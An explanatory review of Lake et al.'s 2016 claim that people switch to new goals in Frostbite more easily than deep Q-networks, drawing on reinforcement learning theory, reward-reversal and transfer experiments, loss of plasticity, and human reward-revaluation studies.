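# How fast people and deep reinforcement learning systems adapt to changed goals: Lake et al.'s 2016 claim and its tests

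## The 2016 claim, the game of Frostbite and the deep Q-network

A person who has learned a video game can usually pursue a new goal in it straight away, such as losing as fast as possible or collecting only the bonus items. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used this ability to criticize the game-playing AI of the day. They compared human players with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that DeepMind had trained to play Atari games from screen images and the score. They argued that someone who knows the 1983 game Frostbite can play it for the lowest possible score on request, while a DQN that has learned the game would have to be retrained.

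Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the goals of a trained network would have "devastating consequences" for its performance unless someone retrained it. In support, they listed eleven new goals for Frostbite and invited the reader to imagine playing for each. They did not test any of these goals on a DQN or report any human players attempting them. They cited modeling work for the broader point that neural networks need a good deal of training or reconfiguration before they can take on an added task, but all of that work is older than DeepMind's main DQN paper of 2015.

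### Rewards, policies and action values

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each step of a task, and the system tries to make the total large. For DQN, the number comes from the game's score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) follows the usual convention that the reward signal defines the system's goal. Changing the goal therefore means changing only the reward function while the game stays the same. A reversed reward is the special case in which every reward has its sign flipped, so a jump that used to earn +10 now earns −10 and high scores become bad.

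A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the learner's task as finding the policy π with the largest expected total reward:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

The s terms are the situations the player passes through, the a terms are the actions that π picks in them, R is the reward function, and E is an average over chance events. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and then following a given policy. Early in a game of Frostbite, the action value of jumping onto the nearest ice floe includes the points for landing on it, the points for later floes and the bonus for finishing the level, with an allowance for the chance of drowning first. A player who knows the action values of the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest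 value.

Model-free methods learn values or actions directly from experience, while model-based methods learn which situation follows from which action and use that knowledge to plan. A model-free learner might learn that a jump is worth about 300, and a model-based learner that the same jump turns the floe blue and adds a block to the igloo. The jump has these effects whatever the player wants, but the value of 300 holds only for a player who wants points. Most of the argument over changed goals depends on this difference.

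### Frostbite, and how DQN learned it

The player steers Frostbite Bailey, who builds igloos by jumping on ice floes that drift across a river in four rows. Jumping onto a white floe adds a block to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Bailey can still stand on a blue floe, but jumping onto it adds no points or blocks. Once all four rows are blue, they turn white again. When the igloo is complete, a door appears, and Bailey must go through it before the temperature falls from 45 degrees to zero. Crabs, clams and snow geese push Bailey into the water, and from level 4 a bear also chases Bailey. Fish are worth extra points. In level 1, each block earns 10 points and entering the igloo earns 160. Both amounts rise with each level, reach 90 and 1,440 at level 9, and then stay the same. EveryGameGoing, an archive of old games, reproduces the manual.

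Researchers play the same game through a software emulator. The Farama Foundation's *Frostbite* page, which documents the current version, lists 18 possible actions. A DQN takes in frames of pixels and puts out one number for each action, its estimate of that action's value. During training the program mostly plays the action with the highest estimate, with some random moves mixed in so that it tries new things. After each move it computes a target:

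target = reward just received + γ × (highest action value at the next screen)

The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for a little less. The program then adjusts the network's connection strengths to bring the old estimate closer to the target. It also stores its experience and revisits each frame about eight more times on average, a technique known as experience replay. The goal enters only through the reward in the formula.

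DeepMind used one network design and one set of training settings for 49 Atari games, but trained a new network on each. According to Lake and colleagues, the networks reached human level or better on 29 games. The network trained on Frostbite did poorly. Frostbite requires planning over many steps, because the player has to reach each floe, leave it before it drifts away, finish the igloo and get back to shore in time. The game does award points for each white floe, so a learner gets some reward before the igloo is finished. Without those points, Lake and colleagues observe, a DQN would have to build a whole igloo by accident before it received any reward.

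### How quickly people and networks learned the game

Most of the quantitative evidence in the 2016 paper concerns learning speed. DeepMind compared DQN with a professional game tester who had practiced each game for about two hours and averaged 4,335 points on Frostbite over 30 sessions of up to five minutes. DQN trained on 200 million frames, which is about 924 hours, or 38 days, of continuous play. That is almost 500 times the professional's practice, not counting the frames replayed during training. After this training, DQN scored under 10% of the professional's level.

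Two improved versions did much better. Schaul and colleagues, in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), had the network replay more often the moments where its estimates had been furthest off, and reached 3,510 points, or 83% of the professional's score. Wang and colleagues, in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), combined this with a network that estimates separately how good a situation is and how much better one action is than another. It reached 4,038 points, or 96%. Later agents have scored far higher. These two versions still learned slowly. The one with prioritized replay was below 3.5% of the professional's score after two hours (random button-pressing gets about 1.5%), at 19% after 116 hours, and at 46% after 231 hours.

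The 96% depends on how the test begins. An Atari game runs the same way every time from the same starting point, so a network can do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues also started their networks from 100 positions taken from a human expert's games, and the 83% and 96% both come from tests of this kind. When play started instead from the beginning of the game, after the network did nothing for a short, random time, the same dueling network scored 7,413 against the professional's 4,335. That is 172% of the professional's score after subtracting the random player's score from both. So by 2015 a DQN variant had either nearly matched the professional or comfortably beaten them, depending on the test. The amount of experience it needed was about the same in either case.

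Lake and colleagues also report some data of their own, which they call informal. Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then played Frostbite in a web browser. Ullman scored 3,520 after roughly five minutes of practice, 3,510 after ten and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes, 4,920 after ten to fifteen, and 6,710 after no more than twenty. These scores are weak evidence that an ordinary beginner passes the professional within twenty minutes, because they come from single sessions by two players with a stake in the result and are compared with a professional's average. They are good enough evidence that people make progress within minutes, and the exact figure hardly matters when the machine practised for hundreds of hours. Whether people's lifetime of earlier experience makes the comparison unfair is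 a separate dispute.

None of these numbers directly measures how fast players adapt to changed goals, because every player, human or machine, was trying to get a high score throughout. In principle, a player could learn the game slowly and then switch to a new goal immediately, or the reverse.

### A new game, an altered game and a changed goal

People tend to group three different abilities together as flexibility. The first is learning a new game quickly, which the figures above measure. The second is coping with an altered game, where the looks or rules differ but the goal stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) includes a test of this kind, with the floes of Frostbite in different positions. The third is pursuing a changed goal in a game the player already knows, which is the ability that the claim about the lowest score concerns.

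The sentence with the "devastating consequences" covers two of the three, since Lake and colleagues predict trouble both from new colors or shapes on the screen and from new goals. These changes may cause trouble for different reasons. A network may fail to recognize a recolored floe. A new goal doesn't change the picture, so a network may recognize everything in it and still do the wrong thing.

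Later researchers have tested the two cases separately. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, includes one set of tests that gives a trained system new tasks in an unchanged simulated world. ("Zero-shot" means performing a new task with no practice on it.) Another set changes the physics. The system trains with a simulated body at 0.5 and 1.5 times its usual mass and damping, and is then tested at the usual values and at double those values. There is less evidence about changed goals, or there was a few years ago. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that much of the work dealt with changes in starting situations or in appearance. It called for more benchmarks in which the reward function varies, especially ones where the goal is more complicated than reaching some target state, as most of the eleven Frostbite goals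 are.

### What the eleven goals demand

Lake and colleagues list their goals without grouping them, but the goals fall into four kinds according to what a player would need to pursue them.

| What the goal demands | Goals on the list |
|---|---|
| New weights or signs on events in the game | Get the lowest possible score; catch as many fish as possible; survive as long as possible; die as quickly as possible |
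| A target for the whole history of play | Get closest to 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 points without going over; touch every floe on screen once and only once; finish each level at the last possible moment |
| Another person | Beat a friend, but only just; teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible |
| Exploration | Reach the furthest unexplored level; find hidden "Easter eggs" |

Goals that change only how much each event in the game is worth are the cleanest test of the claim. Such goals can still require replanning. The collectors' site AtariProtos, on its page *Frostbite*, reports that fish stop appearing after twelve in a level. A player who wants only fish therefore has to keep building igloos to reach the next level, where there are twelve more. A player who ignored the igloo would run out of fish and then freeze.

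A target for the whole history is harder to put into a reward function, because the worth of an event depends on what came before. If the aim is to get as close as possible to 300 points, for example, gaining ten points helps at 290 but hurts at 300. The player also has to notice that the blocks of the first igloo and the bonus for entering it add up to more than 300, so Bailey must stay outside and freeze. A reward function that uses the screen image can handle this goal, as well as the goal of finishing at the last moment, because the screen shows both the score and the temperature. Touching each floe exactly once is harder to specify. The floes change color when Bailey lands, but the colors reset once all four rows are blue, so a single image does not show which floes Bailey has already visited. Rewards in reinforcement learning normally depend only on the present situation and action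 (a Markov reward), and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks no such reward function exists. Adding a memory of past events to the situation often solves this problem, but then the learner needs that memory as well as a new reward. A DQN that failed at the floe-touching goal might fail for lack of memory, so the failure would be weak evidence about its ability to change goals.

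The goals that involve a friend depend on things outside the game. To barely beat a friend, a player must know the friend's score, which a DQN playing alone doesn't receive as input. A DQN also can't teach a friend to play, because none of its 18 actions can be used to explain anything. Another 924 hours of training wouldn't change that, so it seems odd to blame the network's training in particular.

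Exploration goals are hard for a different reason, because they require knowledge the player doesn't yet have. The manual reproduced by EveryGameGoing mentions a "Magic Fish" that appears near the score after an unspecified high number of points, and in the same passage treats 40,000 points as the mark of a real expert. A player who averages 4,335 has probably never seen the fish, and can't find it just by replanning with what they already know. They have to explore. People may well be better at this than DQN because of their curiosity and background knowledge about where programmers hide things, but it is a different skill from putting old knowledge to a new use.

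### Why the lowest score is easy, and what it tests

Playing for the lowest score is much easier than playing for the highest, although the reward function is the same with its sign reversed. The manual lists points for blocks, entering the igloo and fish, and no deductions. (Lake and colleagues remark in passing that birds make the player lose points, but according to the manual, a goose pushes Bailey into the water and the player loses a life.) The lowest possible score is therefore zero, and a player can get it by leaving Bailey on the shore until the temperature runs out.

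Random play already comes close to this. In the tables of Wang and colleagues, a random player averages about 65 points, compared with the professional's 4,335. An untrained network given the reversed reward would start almost at the optimum and would only have to learn to avoid the white floes.

The lowest-score goal tests little besides whether an already trained player can redirect itself. But an agent can pass without redirecting itself. Scrambling the connections of a good Frostbite network, for example, would lower its score to near the random player's 65, which would look like success at the new goal. A convincing result needs a player that scores in the thousands until the goal changes, then scores about zero, and can return to high scores.

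Later in the paper, Lake and colleagues describe the goal as surviving while scoring as few points as possible. To survive level 1, Bailey has to build and enter the igloo, which earns at least 320 points because *Frostbite* counts sixteen blocks for each igloo. Level 2, at twice the rate, earns at least 640. This version requires nearly all the skill of normal play, and the player must also avoid collecting fish. An idle or broken player could not pass. It is the better test, though it is no longer strictly a reversed reward, because staying alive now has a value of its own.

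### The explanation to be tested

Lake and colleagues predict that people will switch goals easily because, in their view, a person who learns Frostbite builds a model of what floes, fish, birds and igloos do. This model does not depend on the goal of scoring points. When the goal changes, the person keeps the model, gives it a new reward function and plans again. A DQN has learned action values for one reward function and has no such model to reuse. Lake and colleagues limit this criticism to the systems of 2016 and expect future neural networks to be different.

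Lake et al. conjecture that a competent player can shift behavior "with little or no additional learning". They add that it is "hard to imagine" how anyone could do this except by planning with a model that accepts arbitrary new rewards. The first statement could be true even if the second is false. People might switch that easily by other means, such as a stock of ready-made habits for different purposes, or predictions about the game that they can quickly rescore. A machine that switched goals at once without a planner would be evidence against the second statement but not the first. If people turned out to need a lot of practice after a change of goal, that would weaken both the first statement and the contrast with DQN.

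Lake et al. also acknowledge a limit on human flexibility. Routine practice can turn a skill into a habit, which they think may reflect a shift from model-based to model-free control. If so, a player who has just understood the game may switch goals more easily than one who has played it for hundreds of hours.

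## What happens inside a trained Q-network when the reward is reversed

If the reward is reversed after a DQN has learned to play Frostbite well and training has stopped, its play doesn't change. The network chooses moves from the screen alone, so it keeps collecting points that now count against it. It can adapt only through further training, and how long that takes depends on what remains from the earlier training.

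### What the reversal changes

DQN learns by a version of the Q-learning rule, which Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, write in its standard form:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × [ R + γ × max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A) ]

S is the current situation, A is the action, R is the reward that follows and S′ is the next situation. The "max" term is the highest action value in S′. The bracketed term is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap one update closes. DQN has far too many possible screens to keep a separate value for each, so it instead adjusts the network's connection strengths, or weights, using moments drawn at random from its replay memory.

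Reversing the reward changes only R. The weights still encode the old values, which also enter the target through the max term, so the target is partly out of date too. The network receives no input specifying the goal, so it has to output the same values for a given screen whatever the goal is. The replay memory is full of old rewards. The program also explores little by this stage, because it makes fewer random moves as training goes on, and it mostly repeats the moves that used to be rewarded.

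The first version of DeepMind's program, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), kept the latest one million frames in memory. During training, it turned every positive reward into +1 and every negative reward into −1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. Reversing the reward therefore only swaps +1 and −1. But the network receives the same +1 for 10 points as for 160, which would be a handicap for a goal such as stopping just short of 300.

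### Why picking the lowest-valued action fails

Without retraining, a program that picks the action with the lowest value instead of the highest can fail to get the lowest score, as a game with two decisions shows. In situation A, "wait" ends the game with 2 points and "jump" leads to situation B. In B, action x ends the game with 10 points and action y with 0. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1).

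| Situation and action | Old value | Old value with its sign flipped | True value under the reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| A, jump | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B, x | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| B, y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest old value at A is 2, for "wait", but the true minimum is 0, which a player gets by jumping and then choosing y. The old value of "jump" was 10 because it assumed the player would go on to choose x, the high-scoring option. A player who wants few points would choose y instead, so flipping the sign of 10 gives the wrong value for "jump". This is the only row where flipping the sign fails, and "jump" is the only action with another decision after it.

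The general argument takes two steps. For any fixed policy, flipping the sign of every reward flips the sign of the expected total, so that policy's action values simply change sign. The best policy, however, is no longer the same one. The old value of an action is the highest expected total that any policy can get after it, while the new value is minus the lowest:

new value = −(lowest total after the action) ≥ −(highest total after the action) = −(old value)

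The two sides are equal only if nothing the player does later affects the expected total. In Frostbite, that is rarely true until the player is about to lose a life.

The shortcut does help to lower the score. In the example it scores 2, compared with 10 for the old policy, and with exact action values it can never score more than the old policy did. It might do well in Frostbite if the goal is to get the lowest score, because a move that drowns Bailey has a low old value and a quick death keeps the score down. For the same reason, it would do very badly if the goal were to survive with few points. A real network's estimates are also least reliable for the actions it seldom took, and those are the actions the shortcut picks.

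Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, use the old values to rule out some actions before any new learning starts. They assume that the new reward is a known function of one or more old ones, compute upper and lower bounds on the new action values, and tighten the bounds step by step. They prove that this never rules out the best policy. In the example, "jump" must be worth between −10 and 0 under the reversed reward. "Wait" is worth −2, which is within that range, so neither action can be ruled out at first. The best action in B is worth 0, and passing that value back to A shows that "jump" is better. This step requires knowing that "jump" leads to B. A Q-network stores only the values, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as the learned model that some agents use for planning.

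### Relearning by trial and error

With a learning rate of 0.1, each new experience of x in situation B moves its value a tenth of the remaining distance towards −10. Starting from 10, the value goes to 8, 6.2, 4.58, 3.12, 1.81, 0.63 and −0.43. The value of x therefore falls below that of y, which stays at 0, on the seventh update.

Situation A takes longer. Suppose the player always picks the action with the highest estimate and updates each value once as it goes. After seven games the player correctly jumps and then chooses y, but the estimate for "jump" is still about 7. That estimate keeps falling towards its true value of 0. After the nineteenth game it is below the estimate for "wait", which is still 2 because the player hasn't waited since the reversal, so the player goes back to waiting in game 20. The player waits in seven games, with others in between, before the estimate for "wait"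 turns negative. From then on it always jumps.

This player recovers without any random moves because its old estimates are all too high. In a game without deductions, the old values are zero or more, and the true new values are zero or less. Each action the player tries turns out worse than estimated, so its estimate drops until another action ranks highest and the player tries that one. Low exploration would probably do more harm if the new goal were, for example, to finish each level at the last possible moment. The network has learned to give delaying a low value, so the program would seldom delay and would seldom receive the rewards that would correct that estimate.

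A game like Frostbite has a vast number of situations rather than two, because the floes, animals, Bailey, igloo and temperature can combine in many ways. Corrections have to work backwards through long chains of moves, because each target contains the estimate for the next screen. DQN also takes steps much smaller than a tenth, because large steps make training unstable. Unlike a table of values, a network also changes its estimates for similar screens when it corrects one. This saves time if those screens need the same correction, but spoils good estimates if they don't.

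### Old rewards in the replay memory

The seven updates in situation B all used new experience, but a DQN with a full memory would also draw old examples in which x earned +10. If half the examples of x are old and half are new, their average reward is 0, and x and y look equally good. The network's estimate for y can't exceed its estimate for x until most of its examples of x are new. With a memory of a million frames, that could take around half a million frames of play.

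Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, trained a system to hold a pendulum at +90 degrees, then at −90 degrees, switching every 20,000 steps and storing all experience in one shared memory. With these conflicting memories, the system learned to hold the pendulum at 0 degrees, a compromise that suits neither goal. To fix this, they emptied the memory at each switch and gave the network a separate output layer for each goal, on top of shared layers that process the input. This worked well, but the training program has to know when the goal has changed. The system was also supposed to master both goals, so switching once and permanently may be easier than this result suggests.

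Stale memory can make a learner look less adaptable than it is. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) compared DQN with Disco103, a learning rule discovered by automated search. Both learned Catch, a game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, and Luo then reversed the controls. The goal stayed the same, but old memories mislead a learner in much the same way as when the goal changes. With its original memory, DQN recovered far less well than Disco103. DQN was slightly ahead when the two had memories of equal size, and clearly ahead when Luo emptied DQN's memory at the switch. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that old samples can also hold back DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of the world, when rewards or goal locations change.

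### Experiments that swap or reverse the reward

There seems to be no published study that reverses the reward of a trained Atari agent and measures how long it takes to relearn. Such a study wouldn't be hard to do, because *HackAtari* (2024), a software tool, lets researchers replace an Atari game's reward function with their own code. The nearest evidence comes from simpler environments.

In *Jelly Bean World* (2020), Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell built an endless grid of items, such as jelly beans and onions, whose rewards can change over time. *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a variant in which the rewards for red and blue items alternate between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. *Position* (2024), a paper about how researchers tune continual reinforcement learning systems, ran a DQN in that variant for 1.5 million steps. The DQN did poorly when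 its settings were tuned on only the first fifth of the run, which covers at most two swaps. Settings that are good for learning a reward function once may therefore be bad when the rewards keep switching.

Agents have adapted better to single changes in small tasks. *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks* (2024) trained an agent on a small grid, then swapped the penalties for leaving by the green and red squares. Retraining quickly produced accurate action values, even when the starting network's estimates were far off. This required varied experience, and agents that retrained only on their own choices or only on expert demonstrations did not reach full accuracy within 20,000 games. Luo also included reversals of the reward's sign, and reports final scores close to the maximum for two versions of Disco103 and for A2C, a standard method that learns a policy directly.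 Those scores show that the learners eventually recovered, but not how long they took.

*Reward Inflation* (2026) comes closest to timing a reversal. It trained a simulated cheetah to run forwards for a million steps, then changed the reward to favor running backwards. The learning algorithm was SAC, which trains a network of action values alongside a separate policy network. Half of the sixteen runs used the paper's own technique, which was meant to keep more of the network's units active. Those runs recovered faster over the first 200,000 steps after the switch, but later the two groups performed about the same. The statistical evidence for the technique is thin (p = 0.044). Still, the experiment suggests that adapting takes roughly tens or hundreds of thousands of steps for a simulated cheetah that has already learned to run. That range is not a reliable guide to Frostbite, where even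 random play comes close to the lowest score.

### When the old network is worth keeping

To tell whether the earlier training helped, one has to compare the relearning time of a warm start, which continues from the trained weights, with the learning time of a fresh network, which begins from random weights. Some of what the old network learned should be useful, because its early layers process the image, and an ice floe looks the same whatever the goal is.

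Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, tested this in an extreme case. They took networks that had mastered a version of Catch, replaced the last layer with random weights, and trained them on the same version again. When they trained only the new last layer, play became close to perfect almost at once. When they trained every layer, the networks improved quickly at first but ended up playing worse than networks trained from scratch. On a version with a noisy background, the fully retrained networks caught about 80% of the balls, compared with nearly 100% for a network trained from scratch. Sabatelli and Geurts suspect that the trained layers and the random last layer fail to adapt to each other.

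This suggests keeping the visual layers and relearning only the last one when the reward is reversed. Relearning may be slower than in this experiment, however, because the goal here never changed. A network learns features that help predict the rewards it is trained on. If a fish and an igloo block both earn +1, the network is less likely to learn to distinguish them, which a player who wants only fish needs to do.

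Transfer between different games is much less reliable. Sabatelli and Geurts measured learning on Atari games by the area under the learning curve. On Frostbite, a warm start from Bank Heist increased this area by 73%, while one from Enduro made almost no difference. The Frostbite agent trained from scratch scored only about 270 points, so there was plenty of room for improvement. On Pong, the same learning method did worse with a warm start from any of the other games. *Actor-Mimic* (2015) had already reported similarly mixed results. Earlier training on several games saved up to 5 million frames or more on some new games, but seemed to slow learning on Robotank.

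Farebrother and colleagues changed the mode within a single game, for example by adding traffic to Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. After 50 million frames in the new mode, the warm start had a higher average score than a fresh network in seven of nine cases. In one mode of Hero, however, it scored 497 and the fresh network scored 1,425. They also found that retraining the whole network generally worked better than relearning the later layers from scratch, and *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020) found it safer than freezing the early layers. These findings are the opposite of the Catch result, perhaps because the old features fit exactly only when the game is exactly the same.

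The Freeway result also shows why a warm start may hurt when the reward is reversed. Farebrother and colleagues think the warm start helped in Freeway because the old network already tended to move up the screen, so it reached rewards sooner. After a reversal, the network's old tendencies lead the player to what it should now avoid.

### Networks that stop learning

A trained network may also have become worse at learning in general, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) defines plasticity broadly as the ability to learn from new experiences.

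*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on five Atari games in rotation. Rainbow played each game for 20 million frames at a time and kept its weights and replay memory when the game changed. It did fairly well the first time it played each game. On later visits it learned more slowly and usually finished with a lower score, until in some games it no longer improved at all. Plain DQN also deteriorated in a rotation of ten games.

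Abbas and colleagues examined the network to find the cause. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, the weights were changing only 20% as much as on the first visit, although the network's errors were large. For a network that had played only Alien, the figure was 75%. Rainbow uses units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and while a unit outputs zero, the weights leading into it receive no correction. In the later layers, fewer than 1% of units were still active. Abbas and colleagues then replaced each unit with a pair, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so that one of the two was almost always active. With this change, Rainbow kept its ability to learn.

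A single reversal might not cause this loss of plasticity. Rainbow learned each game reasonably well the first time, even after tens of millions of frames on other games. Changes within one game also had milder effects. When Rainbow rotated through different modes of a game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, but not in Freeway and mostly not in Space Invaders. But Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that a network can lose plasticity even when its task doesn't change. They trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, another widely used learning method. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt.

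Dohare and colleagues also show that a warm start can help at first and hurt later. They taught a network to classify images, adding five categories at a time, and compared it at each stage with a fresh network. The old network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 categories, and was 5% less accurate at 100. The gap disappeared when they reset a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each training step, a method they call continual backpropagation.

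Loss of plasticity doesn't explain every failure to relearn. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks in a row: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing one past a wall, and closing a window. A fresh network learned the pushing task easily, but a network that had just learned sweeping failed at it completely. Four remedies for loss of plasticity, including the paired units, left its success rate far below that of a fresh network. The same network then did much better at closing the window, which would be very unlikely if it had lost the ability to learn. It failed at pushing because of the particular task it had learned before, an effect known as negative transfer. Starting each task with a fresh network avoided this problem, and copying each finished skill into a second network preserved it.

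Keeping the old skill matters for the Frostbite claim because a player who has really switched goals should be able to switch back. Even with the paired units, Rainbow had forgotten how to play each game by the time it returned to it, though it could relearn the game as well as before.

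## How people respond when a goal changes

In simple laboratory tasks, people usually adjust to a changed reward without more practice, though often only partly. They adjust better when the value of a familiar outcome changes than when they also have to act differently to reach it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people who knew Frostbite tried any of the eleven goals, so evidence for the human side of Lake and colleagues' claim has to come from these simpler tasks.

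### Learning separately that the payoff has changed

To find out whether people can adjust without practice, an experimenter has to keep them from practicing. Reward revaluation experiments do this by teaching the change separately from the choice it affects. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version with sequences of three pictures. Suppose picture A leads to B and then to C, which pays 10 points, while D leads to E and then to F, which pays 1. The experiment has three phases:

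1. The participant sees both sequences from the beginning and learns that A is the better start.
2. The sequences now begin at B or E, and the payoffs have swapped, so that C pays 1 point and F pays 10.
3. The participant chooses between A and D, which they haven't seen since the swap.

A model-free learner would still choose A, because it learned A's value in the first phase and Q-learning would correct that value only after the learner had gone through A again. Someone who knows that D leads to F can work out that D is now better. A participant who picks D at the first opportunity must therefore have used some knowledge of what leads to what.

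That knowledge could take two forms. The participant might plan one picture at a time, from D to E to F, or they might have stored a prediction that D ends at F and look up what F is worth. To tell which one people use, researchers also run games in which the payoffs stay the same but the last pictures trade places, so that A now leads through B to F, and D leads through E to C. Someone who plans step by step should cope equally well with a change in payoffs and a change in paths, but a stored prediction that A ends at C is now wrong, and the participant has had no chance to correct it.

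In a 2017 experiment, 58 people played twenty games of this kind. The payoffs changed in eight games, the sequences in another eight, and nothing changed in the other four. After either kind of change, people's preferences moved toward the start that had become better, but they moved further when the payoffs had changed. When nothing had changed, preferences stayed about the same, so forgetting can't explain the result. People answered fastest when nothing had changed, more slowly after a change in payoffs, and slowest after a change in sequences. They had up to 20 seconds to answer, far more than a Frostbite player has to decide on a jump.

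The same researchers ran a second experiment online, in which players moved through the rooms of a castle and made two choices on the way to a reward. Each game began with 39 practice rounds. Players then learned about the change over nine rounds that did not start in the first room, and finally made one choice from the first room. The researchers excluded 27 people who had not learned the right choices by the end of practice, leaving 88 in the results.

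In another part of this experiment, a large new reward appeared in a room that players could already reach but had had no reason to enter. Only the rewards changed, as with a new goal in Frostbite, but collecting the new reward required a different choice in the second room as well as the first. People found this about as hard as a change in the castle's layout. The odds that they would switch their first choice were roughly twice as high when rewards changed without requiring a new choice in the second room. Even then, some people who should have switched did not.

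The harder case resembles the two-decision game in the last section, where the old value of "jump" assumed a later choice that the player should no longer make. A person's stored prediction of where a choice leads can go out of date in the same way. Most new goals in Frostbite require different moves throughout the game, so they probably resemble the harder case. Getting the lowest score may be an exception, since people can easily think of standing on the shore.

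Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, tracked participants' strategies from one trial to the next and found that people mixed step-by-step planning with stored predictions, in proportions that varied from person to person. When Kahn and Daw changed the task so that stored predictions became less useful, participants relied on them less.

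### Planning mixed with repetition

An earlier experiment suggests that people also repeat whatever has recently paid off, even when a little planning would favor a different choice. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 people play 201 rounds of a two-step gambling game. Players first chose between two symbols, each of which led to its own colored screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen otherwise. They then chose between two options on that screen, each with its own chance of paying money, and those chances drifted slowly throughout the game.

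Model-free learners and planners respond differently to a win on the unusual screen. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat the first choice, because a win followed it, while a planner becomes more likely to switch to the other symbol, because that symbol usually leads to the screen where the win happened.

The group as a whole showed both patterns. Of the 17 people, 14 tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, and 10 showed the sign of planning. Seven of those 10 showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that mixes the two strategies, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

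This is some evidence against the idea that people build a model and plan with it whenever they need to. But the players in this game wanted money throughout, and nobody told them when the odds had changed. A player who hears "now get the lowest score" knows at once that the old values no longer apply. The original version of the game also gave people no real incentive to plan, according to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, which notes that a later version rewarded planning more. How much people plan also depends on mental load, time pressure and stress, all of which are high in an action game like Frostbite.

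### New prices for familiar goods

The closest laboratory match to a changed goal is a game in which the player sees a new reward function before each round. Tomov, Schulz and Gershman published experiments with such a game in 2021, and *Centaur* (2024), a paper on a computer model of human behavior, reprints the instructions. The player walks through a castle whose rooms contain different amounts of wood, stone and iron. Each round begins with a list of market prices, and the reward is the total value of the resources found at those prices. A price can be negative, so a room full of stone may be the best destination in one round and the worst in the next. The data in *Centaur* cover two experiments with 380 people, who made about 200 choices each.

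The main finding is that people tend to solve new tasks by reusing solutions to earlier ones (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025, *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*). Their follow-up study had 38 people in a brain scanner choose between four cities, each with its own fixed numbers of three kinds of gem. Gem prices appeared before every choice. During training, players saw how many gems their chosen city held and what profit they had made. The training used four price lists, and the best choice was always one of the same two cities.

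One of those lists gave +1 for the first gem and −1 for the second, and another reversed these values. Players therefore had to alternate between a goal and its opposite, and they picked the best city on 83% of all training trials, including the early ones when they were still learning what each city held. This is good evidence that people can switch back and forth between two opposite goals. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to new goals, because the players practiced both of these.

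In the test, players saw four new price lists and received no feedback on their choices. The new prices favored the two cities that had been poor choices in training, but players still chose one of their two old favorites on 69% of these trials. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 93% of the time, so they weren't just repeating earlier choices. Their average profit was 147, compared with 77 for random choices.

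The profits on offer show that this was a fairly good strategy:

| New prices of the three gems | Profit from the better old favorite | Profit from the best city |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 80 | 90 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 160 | 180 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 180 | 200 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 240 | 250 |

A player who always chose the better of the two old favorites would average 165, compared with 180 for perfect play. Considering only those two cities therefore lowers the average only slightly and saves some arithmetic. People might search more widely if reusing an old solution gave much worse results, as it would for a Frostbite player who kept building igloos while trying for the lowest score.

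Hall-McMaster and colleagues argue that people store their earlier solutions along with predictions of what each leads to, and use the new prices to choose among them. The brain scans fit this account, since activity related to the old solutions reappeared in visual and prefrontal areas during the test. People may also have lacked the knowledge to do better. They visited each of the two unrewarding cities only about three times in a block of 48 training trials, so they may not have remembered what was there.

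The third gem raises a similar problem because it was worth nothing throughout training. A player who ignored it would choose an old favorite for three of the four new price lists, or 75% of the time, which is near the 69% observed. Such a player would also visit one old favorite twice as often as the other. People visited one on 43% of test trials and the other on 26%. If they had always chosen the better of the two, they would have visited them equally often. However, players went through six blocks with the same structure, so they had a chance to learn that the worthless gem would matter later.

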